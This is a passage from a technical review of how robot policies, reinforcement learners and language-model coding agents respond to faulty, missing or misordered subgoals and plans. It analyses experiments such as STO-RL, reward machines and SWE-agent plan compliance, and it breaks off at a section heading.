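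HiVLA is far less fragile than SCOPE at a similar noise level. It loses 17% of its clean score when 20% of its instructions are wrong, whereas SCOPE loses 84% when 25% of its names are replaced. One reason may be that four of the nine tasks are simple ones, such as clicking a bell, that usually take a single skill and so have only one instruction to get wrong. The HiVLA controller had also trained on correct instructions, while SCOPE had trained on the damaged ones. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they made the wrong instructions, so some of these errors may have been milder than a wrong name in SCOPE.

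In their other experiments, a version of the robot that received the overall task instruction instead of subtask instructions succeeded 78.7% of the time. A rough interpolation between the first two rows of the table suggests that subtask instructions lose their advantage over the overall instruction once about 7% of them are wrong. The margin is narrow because subtask instructions add less than five percentage points even when they are all correct.

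The planner that Yang and colleagues used stays within this margin. After training on data from these tasks, it named both the right skill and the right object 98.6% of the time. The five models they tested without that training, including GPT-4o, did so 36% to 46% of the time. If these models' mistakes do as much harm as the artificial ones, using one of them as the planner would lower the robot's success rate to between 34% and 40%, about half its rate with no subtask instructions.

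*CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a small robot model that plans by writing an ordered list of subgoals at the start of each episode, which it keeps until the end. Before each burst of eight movements, the model also writes a short note on which step it has reached, whether the gripper is open and what to do next. The tests use LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks grouped into suites.

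Lee and colleagues swapped the plan without changing the model or the user's instruction. The unmodified model succeeded in all 40 test episodes, 20 from each of two suites.

| Plan | Spatial suite | Goal suite | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empty | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| From a different task | 75% | 35% | 55% |

A plan for the wrong task did worse than an empty plan by only two episodes out of 40. An empty plan isn't a fair no-plan baseline for this model, which always had a plan during training, so this result doesn't clearly contradict SCOPE, where wrong subgoals did much more damage than having none. With an empty plan, the model's notes on which step it had reached had no steps to refer to, and they went backward in 13% of cases on the Spatial suite, compared with 0.8% normally.

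A fairer baseline is a model that never learned to write plans. Lee and colleagues trained one, and it scored 86.3% on a harder version of the Spatial suite, compared with 87.6% for the model that writes plans. The plan therefore adds very little on tasks like these, yet a model that has learned to use one can lose 20 to 25 points when the plan is blank or wrong. A large drop under corruption shows that an agent depends on its plan, but the agent might have done almost as well if it had been trained without one.

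The damage was greater on the Goal suite. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the order of subgoals, because Goal tasks need several in the right order, whereas a Spatial task is closer to a single movement that the instruction already describes. The results fit this explanation, but Lee and colleagues didn't test order directly. Neither did Yang and colleagues or Lu and colleagues, all of whom changed or removed what the subgoals said but kept their order.

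For a controller that gets one command at a time, a misordered step would be a command it can't carry out yet, such as "fire bricks" before there is any clay. The result would depend on how the controller handles impossible commands, and the evidence on that is not encouraging.

### Robots that look robust because they ignore the command

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave robots valid instructions that conflicted with their habits. Each scene in LIBERO's Object suite contains several objects, but in the standard task the robot always picks up the same one. The researchers kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested four policies that had scored at least 98% with the standard instructions.

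| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

The same numbers would look excellent in a test of robustness to bad plans, if the usual task were the real goal and the new instruction were a planner's mistake. FastWAM would lose only 5% of its clean score when every instruction names the wrong object, because it goes for the usual object regardless of the instruction. Two of the policies behaved the same way on physical robots, where π0.5 went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

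Jiang and colleagues found that the policies' internal activity does reflect the new instruction, since simple classifiers trained on that activity could accurately identify the object the instruction named. But the instruction had little influence on the choice of action compared with the camera images.

How robust a policy looks depends heavily on the scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, the same four policies still completed the usual task in 49% to 87% of trials on the Object suite, but in only 4% to 12% on the Goal suite. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same kitchen with the same objects, so only the instruction indicates which task the robot should do.

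*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports the same pattern for another policy, OpenVLA-OFT. With unreadable instructions, a single version trained on all the suites still succeeded in 100% of Object tasks and 82% to 86% of Spatial tasks, but only 10% of Goal tasks. Because the weights were the same throughout, the difference must come from the tasks. Training also matters. In scenes where the layout already showed what the task was, π0.5 depended more on readable instructions than OpenVLA-OFT did.

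Written reasoning can be just as unimportant. DeepThinkVLA is a robot policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and developers trained it further to make its actions depend on that reasoning. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the policy succeeded 89% of the time with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Individual actions differed from the normal ones in 22.2% of cases with gibberish and 18.6% with no reasoning, but these differences didn't affect whether the robot finished the task, so faultless reasoning from a planner would not have raised its success rate.

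When told to switch tasks on the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes, according to an earlier experiment cited in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own tests, however, all six policies started moving in every episode when given an empty instruction, where the right response is to stay still. Five of them went on to complete some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

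Impossible instructions had a similar effect. When Jang and colleagues asked two versions of GR00T for actions the robot couldn't perform, the robot completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks instead in 61% to 73% of episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and closed its gripper on air.

An unreachable subgoal mostly wastes time for SCOPE's employee, but it may lead these robots to carry out a different task. If a plan calls for moving a kettle that isn't there, the robot might turn on the stove, adding a step that wasn't in the plan. A planner that only checks whether the kettle has moved will record a failure without detecting that the stove is on.

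Jang and colleagues detected these cases by checking after every movement whether the robot had completed any of the ten possible tasks. Most corruption tests check only the original goal, so they can't distinguish a robot that ignores a bad command from one that corrects it. Changing the command to a different valid task in the same scene can distinguish them, because a robot that understands its instructions should switch to the new task.

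The distinction matters even when the plan is right. For example, a digging policy might always go for clay when a scene contains both clay and sand. It would succeed despite the faulty "dig sand" subgoal in the oven plan, and so seem robust. But when the agent later needed sand to make glass, the policy would dig clay again, even if every subgoal was correct.

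## What happens when faulty subgoals only guide training?

A learner that uses subgoals only during training usually copes with a faulty list better than a policy that has to obey one. Its main reward still comes from the real task, so it can learn to depart from a bad subgoal, which SCOPE couldn't do. Faulty guidance can still slow learning a great deal, and mistakes about whether the agent has reached a subgoal appear to do more harm than subgoals in the wrong order.

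### Bonuses that cancel out

The obvious way to train with a subgoal list is to give the agent a small bonus each time it completes a subgoal. In the oven task, the agent might get 0.1 for sawing planks. But it could then burn the planks, fetch another log and saw more planks to get the bonus again. With enough repetitions, this would earn more reward than building an oven.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential, written Φ, gives every state a number, a bit like height on a hill. The learner gets its usual reward plus

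*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If having planks raises the potential, the agent earns a bonus for sawing them and pays it back when it burns them, so the loop no longer pays.

Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Researchers were building potentials from subgoals before language models wrote the subgoals, as in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

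The guarantee holds even if the subgoals are wrong. The best policy is the same whether the potential is built from a nonsensical list or a perfect one. But the guarantee doesn't cover learning speed, and a learner with bad guidance may take far too long to find that policy.

Many learners keep Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A faulty subgoal list is then like a bad first guess about which states are promising, which the learner can correct with experience.

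The equivalence assumes that both learners see the same sequence of experiences, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) argues that such conditions are unrealistically strict. The benefit of shaping also depends on the initial Q-values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a perfect potential in a 25-by-25 grid and found that these values determined whether the agent could easily exploit it. The same list of subgoals might therefore help one learner and do little for another, for reasons unrelated to the list's quality.

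### How STO-RL turns a list into rewards

STO-RL, which Gu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, applies this idea to lists written by a language model. It is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything out during training. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a map and a description of the task. It divides the task into ordered stages and assigns each location on the map to one of them.
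2. A program looks up the stage number *k* for every moment in the recordings and computes the potential Φ = −(*t*/*T*) × (1/*k*), where *t* is the current time step and *T* is the maximum number of steps.
3. The program adds γ times the next potential, minus the current potential, to each recorded reward.
4. A standard offline algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), trains a policy on the altered recordings.

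The potential starts at zero and falls over time, but more slowly in later stages. An agent therefore does best by reaching high-numbered stages early. Gu and colleagues prove that, from any given state, a move that raises the stage number always earns more shaping reward than one that doesn't.

ChatGPT 5.0 wrote the default lists. For a U-shaped maze, it sensibly listed the top corridor, the connecting passage and the bottom corridor. In a four-room task where the agent can reach the goal through either of two middle rooms, it put both middle rooms in one stage, which avoids imposing an order where none exists. In a grid with a cliff, it assigned one square to two stages, although the prompt allowed only one stage per square.

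### Why order errors partly cancel

Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent goes through them in three moves. Let *T* = 10 and γ = 0.95. The language model numbers the stages correctly in one version and swaps the numbers of the two middle stages in the other. The agent makes the same moves in both versions.

| Move | Correct numbers | Shaping reward | Middle numbers swapped | Shaping reward |
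| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stage 1 to 2 | −0.048 | Stage 1 to 3 | −0.032 |
| 2 | Stage 2 to 3 | −0.013 | Stage 3 to 2 | −0.062 |
| 3 | Stage 3 to 4 | −0.005 | Stage 2 to 4 | +0.029 |
| **Discounted total** | | **−0.064** | | **−0.064** |

With correct numbers, the second move changes the potential from −(1/10)(1/2) = −0.050 to −(2/10)(1/3) = −0.067, so the shaping reward is 0.95 × (−0.067) + 0.050 = −0.013. With swapped numbers, the same move looks like a step backward and gets a shaping reward of −0.062. The third move then looks like a jump forward, and its positive shaping reward offsets part of that penalty.

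The totals match because each potential in the middle of the run enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a run of *L* steps, only the ends remain:

total shaping = γᴸΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state is zero because *t* = 0. All successful runs end at the goal, so those of equal length get the same total, however badly the language model numbered the stages in between. A wrong number on the goal would shift their totals equally. Shorter successful runs still get higher totals than longer ones, provided γ is above (*T* − 1)/*T*, which is 0.9 here.

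The individual rewards are still misleading. A move to a higher-numbered stage always earns more than one that doesn't raise the number, so a wrong number always makes some wrong move look better at the moment the agent makes it. The learner has to carry information back from later steps to learn that the gain disappears. It can do this with plenty of data, but may not with few recordings or little training.

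STO-RL is partly protected here because it is an offline method. Misleading rewards can change what it learns from the recordings, but they can't make the agent collect worse ones.

### A dead end that looks like progress

The larger of the two mazes in the STO-RL experiments provides an example with a real mistake. A ball starts in the upper left and has to reach a goal at the lower right. Partway along, the path forks, with one branch going up into a dead end and the other going down toward the goal. ChatGPT's list puts the fork in stage 2, the dead end in stage 3 and the final stretch in stage 4. The dead end is a spurious step because no successful run needs to go there.

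With the experiment's settings (*T* = 500 and γ = 0.999), a ball that enters the dead end at step 100 receives a shaping reward of about +0.033. If it takes the correct branch instead, it remains in stage 2 and loses about 0.001 on that step. It receives about +0.05 only when it crosses into stage 4. The wrong branch is therefore rewarded sooner, although the correct one is better overall. A ball that backs out of the dead end at step 150 loses about 0.051, so the detour brings no net gain.

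If the ball never leaves the dead end, however, its shaping total when time runs out is γᵀ × (−1/*k*), which is about −0.20 for stage 3. A ball that runs out of time in stage 2, perhaps while still trying to find the way, gets −0.30. The agent that stayed in the dead end therefore gets a higher shaping total, even though both agents failed.

Any success still scores higher than any failure, because the reward of 1 for reaching the goal outweighs these differences. But when success is unlikely, waiting in the dead end can have a higher expected score than trying for the goal. For example, if an attempt either succeeds on the last possible step or leaves the ball in stage 2, this happens when the attempt succeeds less than about 13% of the time.

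A learner can remove this problem by bootstrapping at the time limit, which means treating the limit as an interruption and adding its own estimate of the last state's value. If the estimate is accurate, it cancels the leftover potential. The leftover remains if the learner treats the time limit as the true end of the task.

Another complication is that the potential depends on time, which the learner doesn't observe. In the version published at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Gu and colleagues write the potential explicitly as a function of both state and time, but the ball's state consists only of its position and velocity. The same movement can therefore earn different shaping rewards at different times, so the cancellation is probably only approximate in practice.

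A list can also give better guidance even if it would score lower against a reference plan because of its order. In another sequence from the same experiments, the dead end is stage 2, straight after the starting area, even though the two aren't connected. The corridor leading to the fork is stage 3, so entering the dead end at step 100 brings a penalty of about 0.034, while the correct branch leads to stage 4 and earns a bonus at once.

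### How robust is STO-RL?

Gu and colleagues conclude that STO-RL is notably robust to imperfect or noisy subgoal sequences. They base this on the larger maze, where they trained STO-RL with subgoal lists from ChatGPT 5.0, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max and ran 100 trials with each. The ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 lists included dead ends, but they judge the overall order largely correct in all four and call the resulting success rates competitive.

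The experiment compares planners without controlling the amount of noise in their subgoal lists. The lists contain whatever mistakes the models happened to make, at most one or two useless subgoals, and they also differ in other ways, such as where one stage ends and the next begins. No list was in random order. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that one or two dead-end stages didn't ruin training on one maze.

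The comparison with other methods on the same maze is more informative, partly because the default ChatGPT list is one of the faulty ones.

| Method | How it uses the list | Success rate | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The recordings themselves | Not at all | 51% | 415 |
| IQL | Not at all | 17% | 468 |
| HIQL | Not at all (it learns its own subgoals) | 38% | 417 |
| Goal-conditioned cloning | As an input to the policy | 58% | 407 |
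| STO-RL | As shaping rewards | 55% | 381 |

IQL is close to a no-plan baseline, since STO-RL uses the same learning algorithm with shaping added. Success rose from 17% with IQL to 55% with STO-RL, so a subgoal list with a dead-end stage was much better than no list. In SCOPE, by contrast, faulty subgoals were worse than none.

Still, goal-conditioned cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and takes the subgoal as an extra input, did about as well with the same list. It led by three percentage points, too little to mean much over 100 trials, and its paths were about 26 steps longer. The errors in this list may therefore be easy to tolerate, whether or not shaping is especially tolerant. In the U-shaped maze, where the list was correct, cloning did far worse than STO-RL (21% against 68%).

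It's also unclear how much of STO-RL's gain comes from the order of the stages. If every location had the stage number 1, the formula would penalize the agent by between 0.001 and 0.002 per step, and that penalty alone might help. Training with all the numbers set to 1, and again with the numbers shuffled, would separate the effect of the order from the effect of having any dense reward. Results on the two smaller tasks don't answer this question, because every method reached the goal every time by the shortest path, and STO-RL differed only in needing fewer training iterations.

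### Advice with some of its skills missing

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, November 2026) reports a more controlled test on a grid task. An agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room, and it gets a reward only at the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an advice policy, a set of rules that recommends an action in each situation, and the agent learned partly from that advice.

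The advice had eight sub-skills. Kadkol and Wong chose five of them (finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, unlocking it and finding the box) and replaced one or two at a time with random actions. This gave 15 damaged versions, each with a known fault. They trained five agents on each version using a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN).

The table gives average returns, where an undamaged policy would score close to 1.

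| Sub-skill made random | Return from the advice alone | Return after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Unlock the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Go to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Find the box | About 0.2 | Similar only near the end of training |

A DQN without advice stayed near zero throughout, so even badly damaged advice was much better than none. When following the advice did not lead to the door or the box, the agent eventually outperformed the advice it had learned from.

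Finding the box, which takes a series of correct moves, mattered most. Picking up the key and unlocking the door each take only one correct action once the agent is in the right place, and an agent acting at random soon finds it. Among the agents with two damaged sub-skills, the one that could find neither the door nor the box learned most slowly, and its return leveled off at around 0.6. Most of the others reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. Counting the damaged sub-skills would not show these differences, because a single one could add almost nothing to the agent's training time or account for most of it.

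How the agent used the advice mattered just as much. Kadkol and Wong compared two methods on the same damaged advice. In direct warmstarting, the agent trains on successful recordings of the advice policy before it starts practicing, so it learns to prefer the recorded actions, including the mistakes. The agent's return started high, then collapsed to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps as new experience overwrote what it had copied. With one damaged sub-skill, the return had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps.

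Their alternative, value warmstart, teaches the agent which situations are promising without teaching it what to do in them:

1. A network learns to imitate the advice, using only what the agent itself can see.
2. This imitator plays 200 episodes, and the researchers keep the failures as well as the successes.
3. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each situation in those episodes.
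4. The agent starts with the critic's prediction as its Q-value for every action:

*Q*(*o*, *a*) = *V*(*o*)

Here *o* is what the agent observes, *a* is an action and *V* is the critic's prediction. Every action in a situation starts with the same value, so the agent doesn't initially favor the advice's mistakes. It may assign a high value to standing in front of a locked door with the key without favoring any next action. This is very close to Wiewiora's result, in which shaping also amounts to raising or lowering all the Q-values in a state together. Agents trained this way started near zero but didn't collapse.

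The initial values only partly explain why agents reached the box, because in both methods the agent also follows the advice directly during practice, on about a quarter of its actions at first and fewer as training goes on. The methods also differ in whether they keep failed episodes. Kadkol and Wong would need to train agents with value warmstart but no advice during practice to find out how much the initial values and the advice each contribute.

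Random actions are also a fairly mild fault. An agent that moves at random will sometimes find the box, whereas an agent always sent to the wrong room never would. The test resembles a missing step in the oven plan, as if "dig clay" were deleted and the agent left to wander. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a wrong step such as "dig sand".

Kadkol and Wong ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating order errors. They wrote three advice policies by hand. The worst reacted only to the square directly ahead and didn't check whether the agent was carrying anything, so it might try the door before fetching the key. With direct warmstarting, agents that learned from this policy leveled off at a return of about 0.1 on the key, door and box task, while agents with either of the better policies started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. On two easier tasks, all three policies led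 to similar returns within a million steps. The worst policy also navigated poorly, so its trouble with order may explain only part of the gap on the harder task.

### Learning skills in the wrong order

Subgoals can also guide training as a curriculum that determines what the agent practices next. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called AgentOWL that learns this way. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, AgentOWL gets 18 goals, each to touch a particular object. It counts a skill as mastered when it succeeds in more than half of its last 100 attempts, and it can then use that skill as part of harder ones.

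In principle, the order of subgoals should matter a lot during training. An agent that has learned to reach the ladders and platforms on the way to a key can combine those skills, while one that starts with the key has to find a long sequence of moves from scratch. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that AgentOWL can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones leading up to it.

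They compared three orders, with three training runs of 5 million steps for each.

| Order of the goals | Average skills mastered, out of 18 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arranged by hand, from easy to hard | 18.00 | 0.00 |
| Written by a language model | 16.33 | 1.67 |
| Random | 16.67 | 0.67 |

This experiment has the random-order control that the STO-RL study lacks, and the language model's order did no better than a random one. But each order had only three runs. The averages and standard errors imply that the runs with the language model's order mastered 18, 18 and 13 skills, and the runs with a random order mastered 18, 16 and 16. The language model's order has the lower average only because of one bad run, so the experiment doesn't show which order is better.

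When the goals came in a bad order, either the language model's or the random one, AgentOWL gave up on a goal after a limited number of steps, moved it to the back of the queue and returned to it later with more skills. It also restored its earlier skills after a failed attempt, so the failure couldn't damage them. The retrying resembles that of the executor that builds an oven from any ordering by going through the list repeatedly. The result shows that AgentOWL tolerates a bad order when it can retry, but perhaps not when it can't.

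Retrying slows learning, and the final totals don't fully show the delay. AgentOWL had mastered all 18 goals after 1 million steps when they were arranged by hand, but in at least three of the six runs with other orders, it still hadn't done so after 5 million. The choice of learning method mattered more here than the order of the goals, since AgentOWL's average with a random order was well above the 13 skills that three simpler methods mastered with the goals arranged by hand.

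### Mistakes about whether the agent has reached a subgoal

STO-RL depends on a map from states to stages, and an error in that map can give the agent credit for progress it hasn't made. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that STO-RL doesn't account for such errors. Their own system, published in November 2026, tries to account for them.

RM-VLM uses a reward machine, a diagram of the task. Each node represents what the agent has done so far, and an event such as "the agent is on a red object" moves the machine to the next node and may earn a reward. A language model can write the machine from a description of the task. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses pictures of the scene to report which events have happened.

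Writing the machine was the easier part, at least when the prompt asked for a separate machine for each independent part of the task. Given such a prompt and an expert's list of events, the language model wrote a correct machine in all 120 attempts. When asked for one machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as opening a drawer and a window. These failures show that a planner can go wrong by requiring one order when several would work.

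To study errors in the reports, Parac and colleagues trained agents with expert-written machines and correct event labels, then flipped some of the labels at random. In their Logic task, an agent on a grid has to visit six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. Simple tracking treats every label as correct. Belief tracking keeps a probability for each node and uses information about the scene to discount unlikely labels.

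| Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong node under simple tracking | Success with simple tracking | Success with belief tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

At a 5% error rate, simple tracking loses 84% of its clean score, the same share that SCOPE lost with a quarter of its names replaced. Such a low rate is harmful because each recording has so many labels. There are five at every step and about 47 steps on average, so a 2% error rate means nearly five wrong labels in a typical recording. Most of them don't move the agent to another node, but one that does can spoil everything after it. In the table, simple tracking at 2% kept the right node in 54% of episodes and succeeded in 55%, which fits this explanation well.

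These agents still use the reward machine after training, because the finished policy receives the current node as an input. Parac and colleagues flipped labels at the same rate in testing as in training, so the performance losses combine the effects of bad training and bad information during the task. In this respect, the agent resembles SCOPE more than STO-RL does. Training with flipped labels and testing with correct ones would separate the two effects.

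Noisy guidance was still better than none. Agents that only imitated the recordings never succeeded at the Logic task, while simple tracking succeeded 16% of the time at the highest error rate. In a second grid task, which requires the agent to visit three colors in order and avoid triangles, imitation succeeded 10% of the time and simple tracking at the highest error rate succeeded 42% of the time.

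Belief tracking helps by checking whether a report makes sense. For example, if the agent has to reach a red object and every object on the grid has both a color and a shape, a report of "red" with no shape is probably false. In an example from the paper, the model misses 10% of true events and falsely reports 5% of absent ones. When it reports "red" alone, the system still assigns a 94% probability that the agent hasn't reached a red object. When it reports both "red" and "circle", the system assigns an 84% probability that the agent has.

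This requires a fairly good estimate of how often the labels are wrong. On the Logic task with 5% of labels flipped, setting the assumed error rate to half the true rate did no harm, but setting it to double the true rate cut success from 52% to zero. The system then discounted every report so heavily that the agent couldn't learn from any of them.

Natural errors also reduced success when Parac and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm. The vision-language model's judgments of whether a window was fully open were only 59% accurate. When the task was to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, the robot succeeded in 16% of attempts with simple tracking, 53% with belief tracking and 97% with perfect labels. When the task was to put a cube in the drawer, where the labels for the cube were 99% accurate, all three versions succeeded in 84% to 87% of attempts. Belief tracking also used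 more detailed reward machines on the robot tasks, so the probabilities alone may not explain its advantage.

The learning algorithm made about as much difference as the tracking. With the same imperfect labels and belief tracking, replacing IQL with Flow Q-Learning raised success at closing and locking from 53% to 92%, but lowered success on the cube task from 87% to 61%. The same flawed guidance can therefore appear nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on the algorithm that learns from it.

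## What happens when a language-model agent is given a faulty plan as text?

Language-model agents rarely mention faults in the plans they are given, though in principle they could notice a fault and work around it. In coding tests, leaving out a step can do more harm than removing the whole plan, while an unusual order or a harmless extra step often makes little difference. Some of this tolerance seems to arise because some agents never followed the plan closely.

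### Eight versions of a bug-fixing plan

*Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *From Plan to Action*) analyzes 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test code. In most runs, the agent tried to resolve one of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a smaller model that specializes in coding. Newer models may behave differently.

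The standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates to the relevant files, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails, patches the code, and validates the patch with that test and some new ones. The researchers compared this plan with seven other settings.

| Setting | Plan the agent receives | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | None |
| No plan | None | Whole plan removed |
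| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | One phase missing |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | One phase missing |
| Existing tests | Run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests | Two phases added |
| Summary | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, summarize changes | One phase added |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Two phases swapped |
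| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps | None |

No setting contains wrong content, such as an instruction to edit the wrong file.

The models treated even the standard plan differently. Devstral-small went through all four phases in order, but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

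Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug. Following the plan may not have helped, though, because a run that breaks down early also has less chance to finish the plan. For the other two models, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant link between following the plan and fixing the bug.

The better evidence that the plan helps is that all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Without any instructions, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, so it had presumably learned this routine in training. The drop was much larger for the DeepSeek models, which tended to read some files, write a patch and stop. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model had followed the plan least. The researchers suggest that a plan can guide a model's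 reasoning even when the model's actions don't match it.

### Missing phases

All four models fixed fewer bugs when the plan left out reproducing the bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which had done almost as well without a plan as with one, did notably worse. Even with no plan, Devstral-small usually wrote a test to reproduce the bug, and GPT-5 mini sometimes did. Both did so less consistently when given a plan that skipped this phase, as if they took the omission as an instruction.

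This could explain how an incomplete plan can be worse than none. An agent with no plan for building an oven might work out that bricks need clay and dig some. The same agent, given a list that skips from planks to bricks, might assume that someone has already dug the clay.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote almost no reproduction tests in this setting and typically covered only about two of the three remaining phases. It behaved similarly without a plan, often stopping after the patch.

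Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly. This model uses failed tests to identify and improve bad patches, so without validation it submitted them too early. Devstral-small's performance fell less than it had when reproduction was left out. DeepSeek-V3's fell only slightly, probably because it often skipped validation anyway.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more damage than no plan. This is too strong as a general rule, because DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped substantially without a plan but only slightly without validation.

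DeepSeek-R1's results are also hard to use as evidence. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 of the 500 runs. The software couldn't execute them, and the runs ended after repeated errors. This happened even more often, in 413 runs, when the only change to the plan was an added closing summary. A closing summary can't make the bug harder to find, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably reacting to the altered prompt more than to the missing phase. Without these results, the case that an incomplete plan is worse than none rests mainly on GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small.

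Leaving out a phase can also help. Writing a test that reproduces a bug is difficult, and a wrong test can trap the agent in a cycle of patching and failing. With no plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. In the cases the researchers read, the model had skipped reproduction and gone straight to a correct patch. They also suggest that the model may have seen the fix during training and that the standard plan kept it from writing down what it remembered.

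### Added phases

Good software developers run a project's existing tests before and after changing the code. Adding this step to the plan made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran those tests without it. DeepSeek-V3 didn't normally run them, and it fixed fewer bugs when the plan included this step.

The position of the added phase probably matters. Running every test at the start fills the context with long output before the agent has looked at the bug. DeepSeek-V3 then tended to work on the test environment and on irrelevant failures. The closing summary had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1, since it comes after the agent has finished the repair. A sensible extra step can therefore hurt performance if it comes early and the model isn't used to it.

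### A different order

Moving the patching step ahead of the reproduction step hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one. After Liu and colleagues allowed for chance, its success rate was 38% with the reordered plan and 38.3% with the standard one. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed moderately fewer bugs with the reordered plan.

Devstral-small largely ignored the change in phase order. On the bugs it fixed, it covered 99% of the planned phases but scored 0.75 for their order. An agent that follows all four phases in the old order scores exactly 0.75 against the new plan, because three of the four phases are still in the right relative order.

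Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents choosing an effective workflow over the prescribed one. But Devstral-small follows the old order even when it has no plan, so habit explains the result as well as judgment does. A model with equally firm but worse habits would have ignored a good plan too.

The new order isn't really an error, either, because an agent can patch a bug first and write a test for it afterward, just as it can dig clay before fetching the log. A plan that told the agent to validate a patch before writing one would be truly misordered. The study has no such setting, so its results show only that agents tolerate an unusual order that still works.

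### Chance, reminders and harder bugs

Many of these differences are small, so the researchers ran the standard plan three times to see how much the results changed by chance. Between runs, 99 of the 500 outcomes changed for GPT-5 mini and 213 for DeepSeek-R1. They then repeated their comparisons on the tasks with stable outcomes and found the same general patterns.

This check reduces the role of chance but can't remove it. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug 80% of the time. It has a 51% chance of fixing that bug in all three standard runs, which would put the task in the stable group. It still has a 20% chance of failing in the next run, even if the new plan has no effect. So when an agent appears to fix a few more or a few fewer bugs because of a new plan, the difference is weak evidence that the plan mattered.

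Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models, and DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely. Some departures from a plan therefore probably happen because the plan loses influence as the context grows, rather than through a decision to deviate.

The agents followed their plans less closely on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training. Liu and colleagues used 31 of these bugs, all of which at least one model could fix with the standard plan. Across all settings, compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The agents gave up early on reproducing the bug, and the DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without ever reaching validation. The agents may have had less effort left for the later phases because the bugs were harder, or they may have been repeating familiar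 solutions on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the 31 bugs are both harder and less likely to be familiar.

### Damaging plans, requests and tool descriptions

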